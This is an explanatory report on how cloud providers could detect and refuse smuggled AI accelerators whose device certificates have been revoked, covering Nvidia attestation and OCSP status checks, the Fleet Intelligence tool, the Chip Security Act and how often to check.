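# Cloud providers refusing to host revoked AI accelerators

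## What it would mean for a cloud to refuse a revoked chip

AI accelerators are data-centre chips that do the bulk arithmetic behind modern AI. Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, are the best known. Cloud providers buy accelerators in large numbers and rent out time on them. United States export rules bar the most powerful ones from China and several other countries, but smugglers take them there anyway. Recent accelerators hold a cryptographic identity, which the company that issued it can revoke. One proposal is that when an issuer revokes a smuggled chip's identity, cloud providers could check for this and refuse to own the chip, rent out time on it or house it.

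Only some of what a cloud provider would need to refuse revoked chips exists today. Chipmakers already issue the identities, and online services already report whether a given identity is still valid. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States to verify the identity and location of their chips. But no provider appears to have said publicly that it refuses chips revoked for smuggling, and no chipmaker appears to have announced that it revokes chips for that reason.

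AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report of a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. At that deal's average price, a server with eight chips is worth roughly $300,000. Suppose the sales papers for one such server name a data centre in one country, but a year later an inspector finds the rack empty and investigators trace the server to another country. The manufacturer then revokes the identities of all eight chips. The server still works, and whoever holds it has paid a lot for it. One way to earn the money back is to rent the server out, but the holder may need a cloud company to buy it, list it or plug it in.

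### Device certificates and what revoking one does

An accelerator of this kind receives a secret key during manufacture that is meant never to leave the chip. The manufacturer, acting as the issuer, then signs a device certificate, a short digital document that ties the matching public key to that chip. To check a chip, a verifier sends it a new random number, and the chip returns the number signed with its secret key. The verifier uses the public key in the certificate to check that signature, and also checks the issuer's signature on the certificate. Signing a new number requires the secret key, so this check is harder to fake than a serial number, which anyone can copy from a label.

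A certificate on its own looks valid until it expires, so an issuer that wants to withdraw it early has to revoke it. The issuer does this by publishing a statement that nobody should trust the certificate any longer, either in a list or through a service that answers queries about single certificates, usually using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

A revocation is a public notice that has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. It sends nothing to the chip, so the server in the example would go on training models at full speed after the manufacturer revoked its eight certificates. The holder loses very little if every buyer, marketplace and landlord it can deal with ignores the notice, so the proposal depends on cloud providers acting on it.

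### A leaked key and a smuggled chip

Issuers normally revoke a certificate because a secret key has leaked, or may have. Someone with a chip's key can run ordinary software that passes for the genuine chip, and a customer who relies on the chip to protect confidential data may send that data to the impostor. The revocation is a warning that a correct signature no longer shows that the chip is genuine. The chip's owner may have done nothing wrong, and the chip may be where it should be.

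A smuggled chip's key is still sound, and its signature is still good evidence that it is the chip the certificate describes, which is how a provider could recognise it. Revoking the chip uses a security tool to carry out a policy, because the issuer is withdrawing approval of where the chip is or who has it. Export officials use the term "diversion" for taking a chip to a place, owner or use that the rules forbid.

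Certificate revocation can just about distinguish a security fault from diversion. RFC 5280, the internet standard that defines the common certificate format, has a reason code for key compromise and another for "privilege withdrawn", which fits diversion fairly well. However, the reason code is optional, and a provider that sees only "revoked" cannot tell which problem the chip has. The provider ought to treat the two differently, because a lawful chip with a leaked key might still do work that involves no secrets, whereas a diverted chip may put the provider itself in breach of export law. The standard also treats revocation as permanent, apart from a temporary "hold". Permanent revocation suits a leaked key, but is less suitable for a finding of diversion, since investigators can be mistaken and an owner can bring a server back. An issuer that meant to revoke for diversion would probably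 have to publish its reasons every time or keep those chips on a separate list.

### How diversion comes to light

The cryptography cannot detect smuggling, because a chip signs the same way in any country. An issuer can revoke a smuggled chip's certificate only after someone has discovered that this particular chip was smuggled.

Smuggled chips are hard to revoke because each one must first be identified. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" (computing power in units of one Nvidia H100) smuggled to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, so on the median estimate, more than half of the smuggled computing power is publicly undocumented. Even the documented chips may be hard to revoke, because a prosecutor can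 prove a smuggling scheme from invoices and quantities without identifying individual chips.

Audits are better suited to producing such identities. Nvidia visits customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are still where they are permitted to be. An inspector who compares the machines on site with the sales record can identify the missing ones, which are the candidates for revocation, without finding out where they went. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows the inspection date can rearrange the evidence beforehand, so inspections have to come at random or with almost no warning.

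Customs and criminal investigations catch chips in transit. US authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to two people with direct knowledge cited in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. The trackers can also help build cases against the people who profit from the smuggling. Prosecutors may therefore want revocation delayed, since revoking the chips would alert the smugglers that they are being watched.

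The fourth route is to query the chip itself. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a ping-based location check, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip replies with its authenticated identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres away, so a two-millisecond reply puts it within 300 kilometres. The holder can add delay to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem nearer, unless someone has extracted its key and replies from a machine close to the server. Network congestion and indirect routing also add delay, so a slow reply does not show that a chip has moved. A missing reply does not show this either, though a smuggler has good reason to stop a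 chip from replying.

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. It compares methods of tracking chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds pings and physical inspections the most feasible, ahead of other forms of geolocation, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail. Pings are more cost-effective than inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. The paper favours a central ping system, with inspectors following up on its findings.

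CSET says location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an older study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), was more optimistic, estimating that a purely software-based scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two judgements may be compatible, since IAPS priced only the software and a system that uses inspectors must also pay them. CSET expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that in its view have had too little attention. Accuracy is one limit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best, which is often enough to tell one country from another but not to show that a server has moved to a different company across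 town.

A failed location check is a lead for an inspector to follow up. An issuer that revoked chips on that evidence alone would eventually revoke those of an honest company with a broken network link. Someone also has to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be. CSET recommends that a single body do this however often a chip changes hands. That body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. A revocation scheme would need a similar record of chip locations.

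Nvidia's new requirement supplies part of what a cloud would need to refuse a revoked chip. The company's Fleet Intelligence software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, which are newer and usually smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date. Under this arrangement, clouds send information to auditors. To refuse revoked chips, clouds would also need to receive information from auditors, so that a cloud offered a second-hand server could learn that an auditor elsewhere had found it missing.

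### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a later version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require that exported data-centre AI chips have a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether anyone has diverted them. Regular on-site audits would count, as would pings to a trusted server, or written assurances from a US-headquartered company, or another company the Secretary finds reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location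 and current user.

Huizenga's text has no provision on revoking certificates or on what clouds may host, and it exempts chips inside the United States. It also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Revoking a certificate leaves the chip running, so it is probably not a kill switch, although a rule requiring every cloud to refuse the chip would be closer to one in effect. The clause covers only what the text directs the Secretary to require, so it does not stop a chipmaker from revoking a certificate or a cloud from refusing a chip voluntarily.

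The March committee text, which Rehman quotes, called for a final rule that "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in permitted hands. The June text softened this to "may include". Rehman, who claims no legal experience, adds that the main deadline was 180 days in the 2025 bill, that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, and that the record of locations and users should not be optional. The last point matters most for revocation, because without such a record an issuer would have to rely on its own sales files.

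The chip industry has disputed whether the checks can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence, less than three weeks later, makes his account easier to believe.

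Whether the Act becomes law depends on the final defence bill. The House passed its version in July while the Senate's was stalled (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). That month, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, cited unnamed sources who said the Senate's package of agreed amendments would include the Act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, also backed it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), more cautiously described his endorsement as a first signal of support for measures that committee lawmakers want in the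 bill. On 4 December the final text was still days away, so the Act's inclusion looked very likely but was not yet confirmed.

### Three positions a provider can be in

What refusal would amount to in practice depends on whose chip it is.

The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, usually own the accelerators they rent out, as do many neoclouds. The holder of the smuggled server would try to sell it to such a company, perhaps through a broker. To refuse it, the company would check the eight certificates before paying and send the machine back. If the chips were revoked after the purchase, the company would have to take working hardware out of service and bear the loss. An owner has full control of the machine and can run the check at any time. However, the owner may also be the party that diverted the chips, in which case the scheme would depend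 on that company refusing to use its own hardware.

Other providers run marketplaces where owners list spare accelerators, customers rent them by the hour, and the marketplace takes a share of the rent. The holder of a revoked chip would open an account and list the server that contains it. To refuse the chip, the marketplace would decline the listing, or remove it after finding that the chip's certificate has been revoked, and lose its share of the rent. The marketplace can request a signature from the chip before accepting the listing, but the owner still administers the machine and could try to forward the request to a different chip that hasn't been revoked.

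A colocation company rents out space, power and cooling, and the customer brings the servers. The company normally has no login on those machines and may know little more than their size and power draw, so it could not query the chips without the customer's help. To refuse revoked chips, it would have to write the check into the lease. The customer would have to produce a signed result for every accelerator before the power goes on and at intervals afterwards, and would lose the space if a chip failed the check or the results stopped coming.

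## How a provider can read an accelerator's revocation status

The signed result that a colocation customer would hand over, or that a careful buyer would ask for, comes from attestation, a procedure Nvidia built for confidential computing. Confidential-computing hardware lets customers process data such as medical records or trade secrets on rented machines without the machines' owner seeing it. The customer first has to confirm that the chip is genuine and runs unaltered firmware, which the chip shows by providing a signed report of its identity and the state of its firmware. Attestation includes a revocation check, so a cloud that can attest a chip can also find out whether Nvidia has revoked it.

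### One check, step by step

Suppose the holder of the smuggled eight-chip server offers it to a cloud company, which puts it on a test bench. An engineer installs Nvidia's attestation software, which acts as the verifier and checks each chip in turn.

The verifier generates a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip. The chip takes measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It puts them in a report with the nonce and signs the report with its secret key. Because the nonce is new, the seller cannot replay an old report from a chip it no longer has.

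The chip also supplies a chain of certificates, which must contain five according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The bottom one is the chip's own device certificate. Each certificate is signed with the key of the one above it, up to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier already has. The verifier checks every signature in the chain, so a seller cannot substitute a forged certificate. It then uses the public key in the device certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that the report and the certificate contain the same firmware identifier.

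A revoked chip passes all of these tests, because revocation does not alter the certificate or the key. The verifier therefore has to check with Nvidia. For each certificate in the chain, it sends an OCSP request to Nvidia Device Identity Services, which Nvidia describes as a publicly accessible web endpoint for its certificates. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the request identifies the certificate by its serial number (a different number from the one on the circuit board) and by hashes of the issuer's name and key. Nvidia's service signs the response, which gives the certificate's status, the time of the response and the period for which it is valid.

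The status is "good", "revoked" or "unknown". "Good" means only that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, so the service also returns "good" for an undetected smuggled chip. "Unknown" means the service does not recognise the certificate. If the chip's signatures are all valid, the cause is probably an error in the query or in Nvidia's records.

The verifier can put a second nonce into the OCSP request, which Nvidia's service includes in its signed response. Without the nonce, someone who controls the network could replay a "good" response from before the revocation. The sample command in Nvidia's documentation omits the nonce and doesn't check the response's signature. That is fine for trying out the service, but a company deciding whether to pay $300,000 for a server should turn on both protections.

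Finally, the verifier compares the chip's measurements with the values Nvidia expects. Nvidia publishes these values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for each version of the driver and of the chip's built-in firmware. The files have their own certificates, and the verifier checks their status too.

A provider can run the verifier on its own machines or send the chip's evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which performs the same checks and returns the result. The local verifier still depends on Nvidia for the chip's revocation status.

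### Where the result shows a revocation

The software returns its findings as a list of "claims", each with a name and a value. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes three versions of the list. A provider looking for revoked chips needs version 3, where the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` covers the chip's own certificates. Three of its fields matter most:

- `x-nvidia-cert-status` is "valid", "expired", "invalid" or "revoked".
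- `x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status` gives the OCSP answer: "good", "revoked" or "unknown".
- `x-nvidia-cert-revocation-reason` gives the reason, if the certificate is revoked.

Two more fields record whether the nonce in the OCSP answer matched and whether the answer's signature was valid.

Version 2 combines all this into one true-or-false claim. The claim is true only if the certificate chain is valid, belongs to Nvidia, has not expired, contains no revoked certificate and matches the report's firmware identifier. If the claim is false, the provider cannot tell a revoked chip from one with an expired certificate.

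Version 3 repeats the same fields for the driver file and the firmware file, so a provider that searched the result for the word "revoked" might turn away a lawful chip because Nvidia had revoked an old driver. In that case, Nvidia advises switching to a driver version it has not revoked.

The claim also gives a single status for the chip's whole certificate chain. Nvidia's troubleshooting guide attributes a revocation failure to "one or more certificates in the chain", and each higher certificate covers many chips. If Nvidia revoked a higher certificate after a security failure, every chip below it would fail the check. To confirm that Nvidia had targeted a particular chip, a provider would have to query that chip's own certificate separately, which the OCSP service allows.

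The reason field could hold the codes that distinguish a leaked key from a withdrawn privilege. Nvidia's software already fills in a separate warning claim when the reason is a temporary hold on the certificate. An issuer might use a hold when an auditor has reported a chip missing and its owner has not yet had a chance to explain. Existing software would then show the hold to anyone who checked the chip, with no new protocol.

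Some providers may never see why a certificate was revoked. The troubleshooting guide for the Python version of the software lists error 5002 for a revoked certificate and 5003 for an unknown one, and the remote service returns these codes with an empty set of claims. A provider that wants to treat diversion differently from a leaked key would then have to make its own OCSP query or ask Nvidia.

Nvidia advises anyone whose chip has a revoked certificate to "stop the use of the current device or software" and get another. This is security advice for an honest owner whose chip may not be trustworthy. When a chip has been diverted, the chip itself is sound and the concern is how the holder got it. The advice fits that case poorly, because a manufacturer is unlikely to want to replace a smuggler's chips.

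### Repaired memory and other false alarms

A chip can fail attestation even though nobody has revoked it. The best-documented case comes from Nvidia's own repairs. Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, have stacks of fast memory beside the processor. When diagnostics find a faulty memory channel on certain Hopper chips, Nvidia can shut off that channel permanently by programming fuses in the hardware, so the owner keeps a working chip and doesn't have to send it back.

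The repair also changes the chip's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a message about mismatched measurements. According to Nvidia's advisory, these failures result from a deliberate hardware change and are not a security vulnerability. Installing a newer driver fixes them.

This matters for second-hand servers, where repaired chips are probably more common than in new ones. A buyer who looked only at the overall pass or fail would reject them. So would a buyer who followed the general troubleshooting advice, which is to replace a system if a mismatch persists with supported software. The certificate status separates the cases:

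| Problem | Status of the chip's certificates | Other sign in the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has revoked the chip | Revoked | Measurements can still match | None that the holder can apply |
| Repaired memory with an old driver | Valid | Measurements do not match | Install a newer driver |
| Nvidia has withdrawn the driver version | Valid | The driver file's certificate is revoked | Install a different driver |

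A cloud provider that wants to refuse diverted chips should base the refusal on whether the chip's own certificate has been revoked and why. A failure elsewhere in attestation may be a good reason not to put confidential data on the chip, but it is very weak evidence of smuggling.

### Access, licences and old answers

Nvidia runs the status service and sets the terms for using it. It announced that from 15 August 2025 its attestation services, including OCSP, would require an access key, which users get by opening an Nvidia account. Requests without a key would face rate limits that "significantly reduce service performance". A marketplace screening thousands of listings would notice these limits, though a company testing one server might not.

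The licence could be a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's API documentation restricts users without an enterprise licence to developing a confidential-computing service, and requires a commercial licence to offer the software as part of a paid service. It is unclear how these terms apply to a broker who only wants to know whether a used server contains revoked chips. If cloud providers and resellers are to check routinely, it would help if Nvidia exempted simple status queries from these terms, or at least said that they are free.

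Nvidia can also see which certificate each query is about, the network address it came from, and the account whose access key was used. If someone asked about a chip that an auditor had reported missing, Nvidia would have a lead on where the chip had gone. This helps enforcement, but it might also make some providers reluctant to ask, particularly those that do not want a supplier to know what second-hand hardware they are considering.

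Some data centres have no connection to the public internet, for security or because local law keeps data in the country. For these, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which its *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-site system that stores copies of reference files and OCSP data. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia. The operator cannot change a stored "revoked" to "good" without invalidating Nvidia's signature. But a stored answer can be out of date, and it cannot contain a nonce the verifier has just generated, so the verifier has to rely on the dates in the answer.

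A provider relying on an earlier status response may not learn of a revocation until the next update. In the sample response in Nvidia's API documentation, the next update comes 24 hours later. That sample concerns a certificate for reference files, and the period for a chip's certificate may differ. A day's delay could be serious when a key has leaked and an impostor is collecting confidential data. It matters much less for diversion, since auditors and investigators may take months to identify a smuggled chip.

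A provider with a normal connection still depends on Nvidia's servers being up. If they are down, the verifier returns an error instead of a status, and the provider needs a rule for what to do with the chip in the meantime.

### Chips that can and cannot answer

Nvidia's generations differ in how easily a provider can check them. The H100 can attest, but in its troubleshooting guide Nvidia tells users whose chips return no report to check that confidential-computing mode is on. Most rented servers probably run without it. A buyer could turn the mode on for an acceptance test, if the rest of the server supports it, and turn it off afterwards. Doing this every day on a busy machine would be impractical.

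A provider can use a verifier other than Nvidia's. Intel (2026) lists the H100 and the newer B200 as chips that its Trust Authority service can attest, together with the protected virtual machine that uses them. This lets a cloud independently check the chip's evidence, but revocation is always the issuer's decision.

For accelerators from other companies, a provider would need the same things: a key unique to each chip, a trustworthy copy of the maker's root certificate, and a status service that outsiders can use. AMD provides most of this for its EPYC server processors, publishing certificates and revocation lists online. Its Instinct accelerators, which compete directly with Nvidia's, do not appear to have a public service that reports the status of individual chips.

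Google designed its TPUs, and Amazon its Trainium chips, mainly for their own data centres. Each company makes, owns and hosts its chips, so it can look up a missing one in its own inventory and has had little reason to build a public status service. The chips are also hard to use outside their racks and networks, which makes them less attractive to smugglers. That protection weakens as Google places TPUs in other companies' buildings. For now, though, a scheme for refusing revoked chips would in practice start with Nvidia's.

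### Fleet Intelligence

So far the provider has had to decide to run a check, but Fleet Intelligence, the tool Nvidia will require of neoclouds outside the United States, runs one on a schedule. Nvidia designed it to help data centres find overheating, idle or faulty chips, and originally presented it as an optional service for customers to install themselves. According to Martin, Nvidia promoted it in a blog post in May 2026, and it was generally available by then.

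The service uses an agent, a small program that runs on each server in the customer's data centre and sends data to a system that Nvidia hosts. The agent's source code is public, so a customer can see what it collects. By default it sends health data every minute, including power use, temperature, memory use and errors. It only reads from the machine and does not change its settings.

For export enforcement, the inventory is more useful than the temperatures. Nvidia's *Get detailed node information* lists what the service can store about each server: its network addresses, its location (city, region, country and coordinates), and, for each chip, a serial number, a unique identifier and the serial number of the chassis. An auditor could compare these with the sales record remotely, but would still need to visit the site to confirm that the racks match the data.

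The agent checks identity by attestation, collecting signed evidence from each chip and forwarding it to Nvidia's remote service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists a default interval of 24 hours between checks and a minimum of five minutes. Operators can also run the check on demand.

Fleet Intelligence reads revocation status. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* includes the OCSP status of each chip's certificate chain and the reason for any revocation, in the same fields as the version 3 claims. A neocloud that runs the tool on chips that can attest therefore already has the information it needs to refuse revoked ones.

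The tool accepts Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, a range that goes back to the A100 of 2020. But Nvidia's *DEB Installation* limits attestation within Fleet Intelligence to Blackwell and newer chips, and to systems outside confidential-computing mode. For a Hopper chip such as the H100, the service still shows a serial number and a location, but without a signature from the chip to back them up. The operator has full control of the server and could alter the open-source agent to send false serial numbers, though it could not forge a Blackwell chip's signature in this way. This gap matters because a large share of the chips smuggled before 2026 were presumably Hopper or older.

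Location rests on weaker evidence. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, cites an Nvidia official who said the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes the current system as using communication delays, along with data from the servers. Nvidia does not appear to have published how it turns these into coordinates, or how well the method works against an operator trying to mislead it. For example, the agent can send its traffic through a proxy, so the internet address Nvidia sees may belong to a machine elsewhere.

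Auditors should also distinguish the measured location from the "compute zone", a label for the data centre or region a server belongs to. Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the agent passes this label to the service, so the operator chooses it. A server in the wrong country could therefore be labelled as being in a permitted one.

For audits, Nvidia can sign an inventory report that anyone can verify with free software. According to Nvidia's *Reports*, a successful verification proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the contents are true or complete. A customer can limit a report to certain zones, groups of servers or tags before Nvidia signs it, and chips that the customer never enrolled will not appear. The report could be quite useful to an auditor if it is unfiltered and the auditor can count it against a purchase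 record. A seller might also give a signed report to a buyer as evidence of where a server has been.

#### What happens when a chip fails

When a chip fails the check, the operator can see the result on a dashboard, include it in reports, and have the service send alerts by email, Slack, or an automatic message to another program. A cloud provider could use these automatic messages to take the server out of its rental pool, but it would have to build this itself. Fleet Intelligence does not stop the chip, and Nvidia's announcement does not commit the company to any response when a check finds a revoked certificate. Nvidia has said that the software cannot modify a chip's configuration or operation and that its GPUs have no kill switches.

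The operator can also stop the checks, either by changing a setting that turns attestation off or by running the "unenroll" command, after which the agent no longer sends data to Nvidia, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. These features are reasonable in an optional monitoring tool, since people retire servers and change suppliers, but a compulsory system would have to respond when a server stops reporting. Nvidia could notice this because the service records when each server last reported. Servers removed automatically after going offline also continue to appear in inventory reports, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, though someone would still have to ask the operator where the server went.

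#### The November requirement

Nvidia said in its 30 November announcement that coverage was more than 100,000 GPUs. That is small compared with the hundreds of thousands it says it runs in its own DGX Cloud, and well below Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China, although those two figures are in different units. Nvidia did not say how many of the 100,000 are recent enough to attest.

Nvidia's announcement does not specify a penalty for neoclouds that refuse. Commercial pressure may be enough to persuade those that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would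 adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. A company that buys smuggled chips through brokers has less to lose by refusing, because its supply does not depend on Nvidia's approval.

### Serial numbers as a fallback

For chips that cannot readily attest, a provider could use a list of serial numbers instead. When an inspector finds a server missing, the manufacturer or BIS would publish the serial numbers of that server's chips, or let providers look up one number at a time. A buyer would read the numbers from the server's software, compare them with the labels on the boards, and check both against the list.

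Such a list would cover an A100 as well as the latest Blackwell, and chips from AMD as well as Nvidia. It would not require confidential-computing mode, and each entry could state why the chip was listed, which agency reported it and whom to contact about a mistake. It would also suit audits, because an inspector who compares racks with a sales record probably already has the serial numbers. To revoke a chip's certificate, the issuer must also know which certificate belongs to which serial number. Fleet Intelligence could help build a record of these matches for newer chips, since it stores serial numbers and attestation results for the same server.

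A serial number can be faked because the chip does not sign it afresh for each buyer. The buyer has to trust a label that the seller can replace and software that the seller may have altered. A smuggler who knows that a server is on the revocation list can give it the numbers of a lawful one. Checking the chassis number and the unique identifiers too would force the smuggler to keep more details consistent, but these also come from the untrusted machine. Certificates are much harder to fake, though anyone who copied a chip's identity could make another device pass as that chip.

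Wrong serial numbers can also be honest errors. Nvidia's release notes record a bug, since fixed, that made Fleet Intelligence show duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. A provider that automatically refused hardware with duplicate numbers would have refused lawful chips. A match with the list is therefore a reason to stop a purchase and ask the seller for invoices and shipping papers. Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because a provider would also find none if the seller had changed the numbers.

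## When to check, and what to do with a chip that fails

A clean result, whether from a certificate or a list of serial numbers, describes a chip only at the time of the check. An issuer could easily revoke a smuggled server's chips after a cloud company has bought, installed and rented them out. A provider that checks only at purchase would miss these revocations.

### From purchase to rental

The cheapest time to find a revoked chip is before paying for it. A test-bench check of the $300,000 server would catch any chip that Nvidia had already revoked, but not chips that nobody has yet reported. A dishonest seller could also show the buyer one server and ship another, so the buyer should keep a copy of the eight device certificates and attest the chips again on delivery. If the certificates differ, the seller has swapped the hardware. The second check also catches revocations made during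 shipping, and a buyer who has held back part of the price can still act on them.

Months may pass before the server joins the rental pool, and a repair shop may replace one of its chips in the meantime. The provider is already installing its own software when the server joins, so attestation adds little work. The same check makes sense whenever a server comes back from repair.

A check before each rental catches chips revoked since the last one, and the provider can give the customer a different server. How much this helps depends on the length of the rental. A machine rented by the hour might be checked several times a day, but a cluster that an AI lab rents for a year is checked only once. Some providers also have no convenient time to check. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes neoclouds that, when tested, lacked automated setup and so passed machines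 from one tenant to the next without reinstalling them.

### Checking while a tenant has the machine

Only a check during the rental can catch a revocation partway through a long contract. This check is also the hardest to run, because the tenant may control the server. According to Nanos and colleagues, frontier AI labs rent "bare metal", meaning whole servers that they administer themselves, and generally give the operator read-only access. The Fleet Intelligence agent runs as an ordinary background service, which anyone with administrator rights can stop with one command. Tenants also have reasons to distrust a provider's monitoring. At one neocloud, the testers' dashboard used a key that gave access to the logs and metrics of every other tenant.

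A provider can learn of a revocation without touching the tenant's machine, because an OCSP request needs only the certificate. If the provider saved the certificates when the server joined the pool, it can query their status every day. It may need new copies after a firmware update, since a device certificate contains a firmware identifier. These queries cannot show that the same chips are still in the server, so the provider should attest the chips again when the tenant leaves.

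### How long a revoked chip stays in service

The longest time a revoked chip can go unnoticed is roughly:

longest delay = time between checks + lifetime of a stored answer

Suppose Nvidia's service signs a "good" answer at noon on Monday, valid for 24 hours like the sample in Nvidia's documentation, and Nvidia revokes the chip a minute later. A provider that checks daily at 11:55 a.m. reads the stored answer on Tuesday, which is still valid, and passes the chip. It discovers the revocation on Wednesday, almost 48 hours late. If it checked weekly instead, it would discover the revocation the following Tuesday, almost eight days late.

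| Time between checks | Longest delay with fresh answers | Longest delay with stored answers valid for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 30 hours |
| 1 day | 1 day | 2 days |
| 1 week | 7 days | 8 days |

The six-hour interval has a precedent in website security. Palo Alto Networks' *Certificate revocation status monitoring* describes a commercial service that checks public web certificates at the same interval.

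A nonce guarantees a fresh answer only if the provider rejects any answer without it, because the OCSP nonce standard published by the RFC Editor lets a status service leave it out. A provider that prefers to store answers can limit their age. The software in Nvidia's *OCSP Client* keeps an answer until it expires or reaches the provider's age limit, whichever comes first. With a one-hour limit, the longest delay for daily checks falls from 48 hours to 25.

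Daily checks add very little load compared with weekly ones. A provider with 10,000 chips and five certificates per chip would send 50,000 queries a day, or 1.5 million a month. Let's Encrypt, a large issuer of website certificates, handled about 340 billion status queries a month at its busiest in 2025, according to its *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025).

The benefit of daily checks is also modest if diversion is the only concern. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, though real prices vary with the chip and the contract, an eight-chip server rents for $576 a day. Moving from daily to weekly checks then gives the holder of a revoked server at most six more days of rent, or about $3,500, which is small compared with the server's $300,000 value. The risk of a leaked key is the stronger reason for daily checks.

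### What web browsers did when no answer came

At some point, the status service will be down when a check is due. The provider can then treat the chip as having passed ("soft-fail") or as having failed ("hard-fail").

Web browsers have faced this choice for decades, because secure websites also use certificates that an issuer can revoke. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 certificate configurations. With default settings, no browser both checked every revocation correctly and rejected certificates whose status was unavailable. The mobile browsers did not check at all. The researchers also scanned the internet and found that issuers had revoked more than 8% of the valid certificates they collected, and almost 1% of the certificates that websites were still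 using.

Browser makers had a commercial reason to soft-fail. If a certificate issuer's server is down, a browser that refuses to load the page looks broken beside a rival that loads it. But soft-fail also lets an attacker who can block the status server switch off the check. Liu and colleagues preferred hard-fail, partly because users' complaints would push issuers to run more reliable servers.

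They also describe a standoff that could easily recur with accelerators. Website administrators argued that they didn't need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocations, while browser makers argued that they didn't need to check because administrators rarely revoked. Cloud providers have little reason to check for chips revoked over diversion when no chipmaker has announced any such revocations, and chipmakers gain little by revoking smuggled chips if no cloud provider checks.

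Ten years later, most browsers still soft-failed when an OCSP server was unreachable, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025). In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) concluded that the protocol was not making anyone more secure. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead. Its reasons included the effort of running the service and the risk to privacy, since each query can reveal which website someone is visiting.

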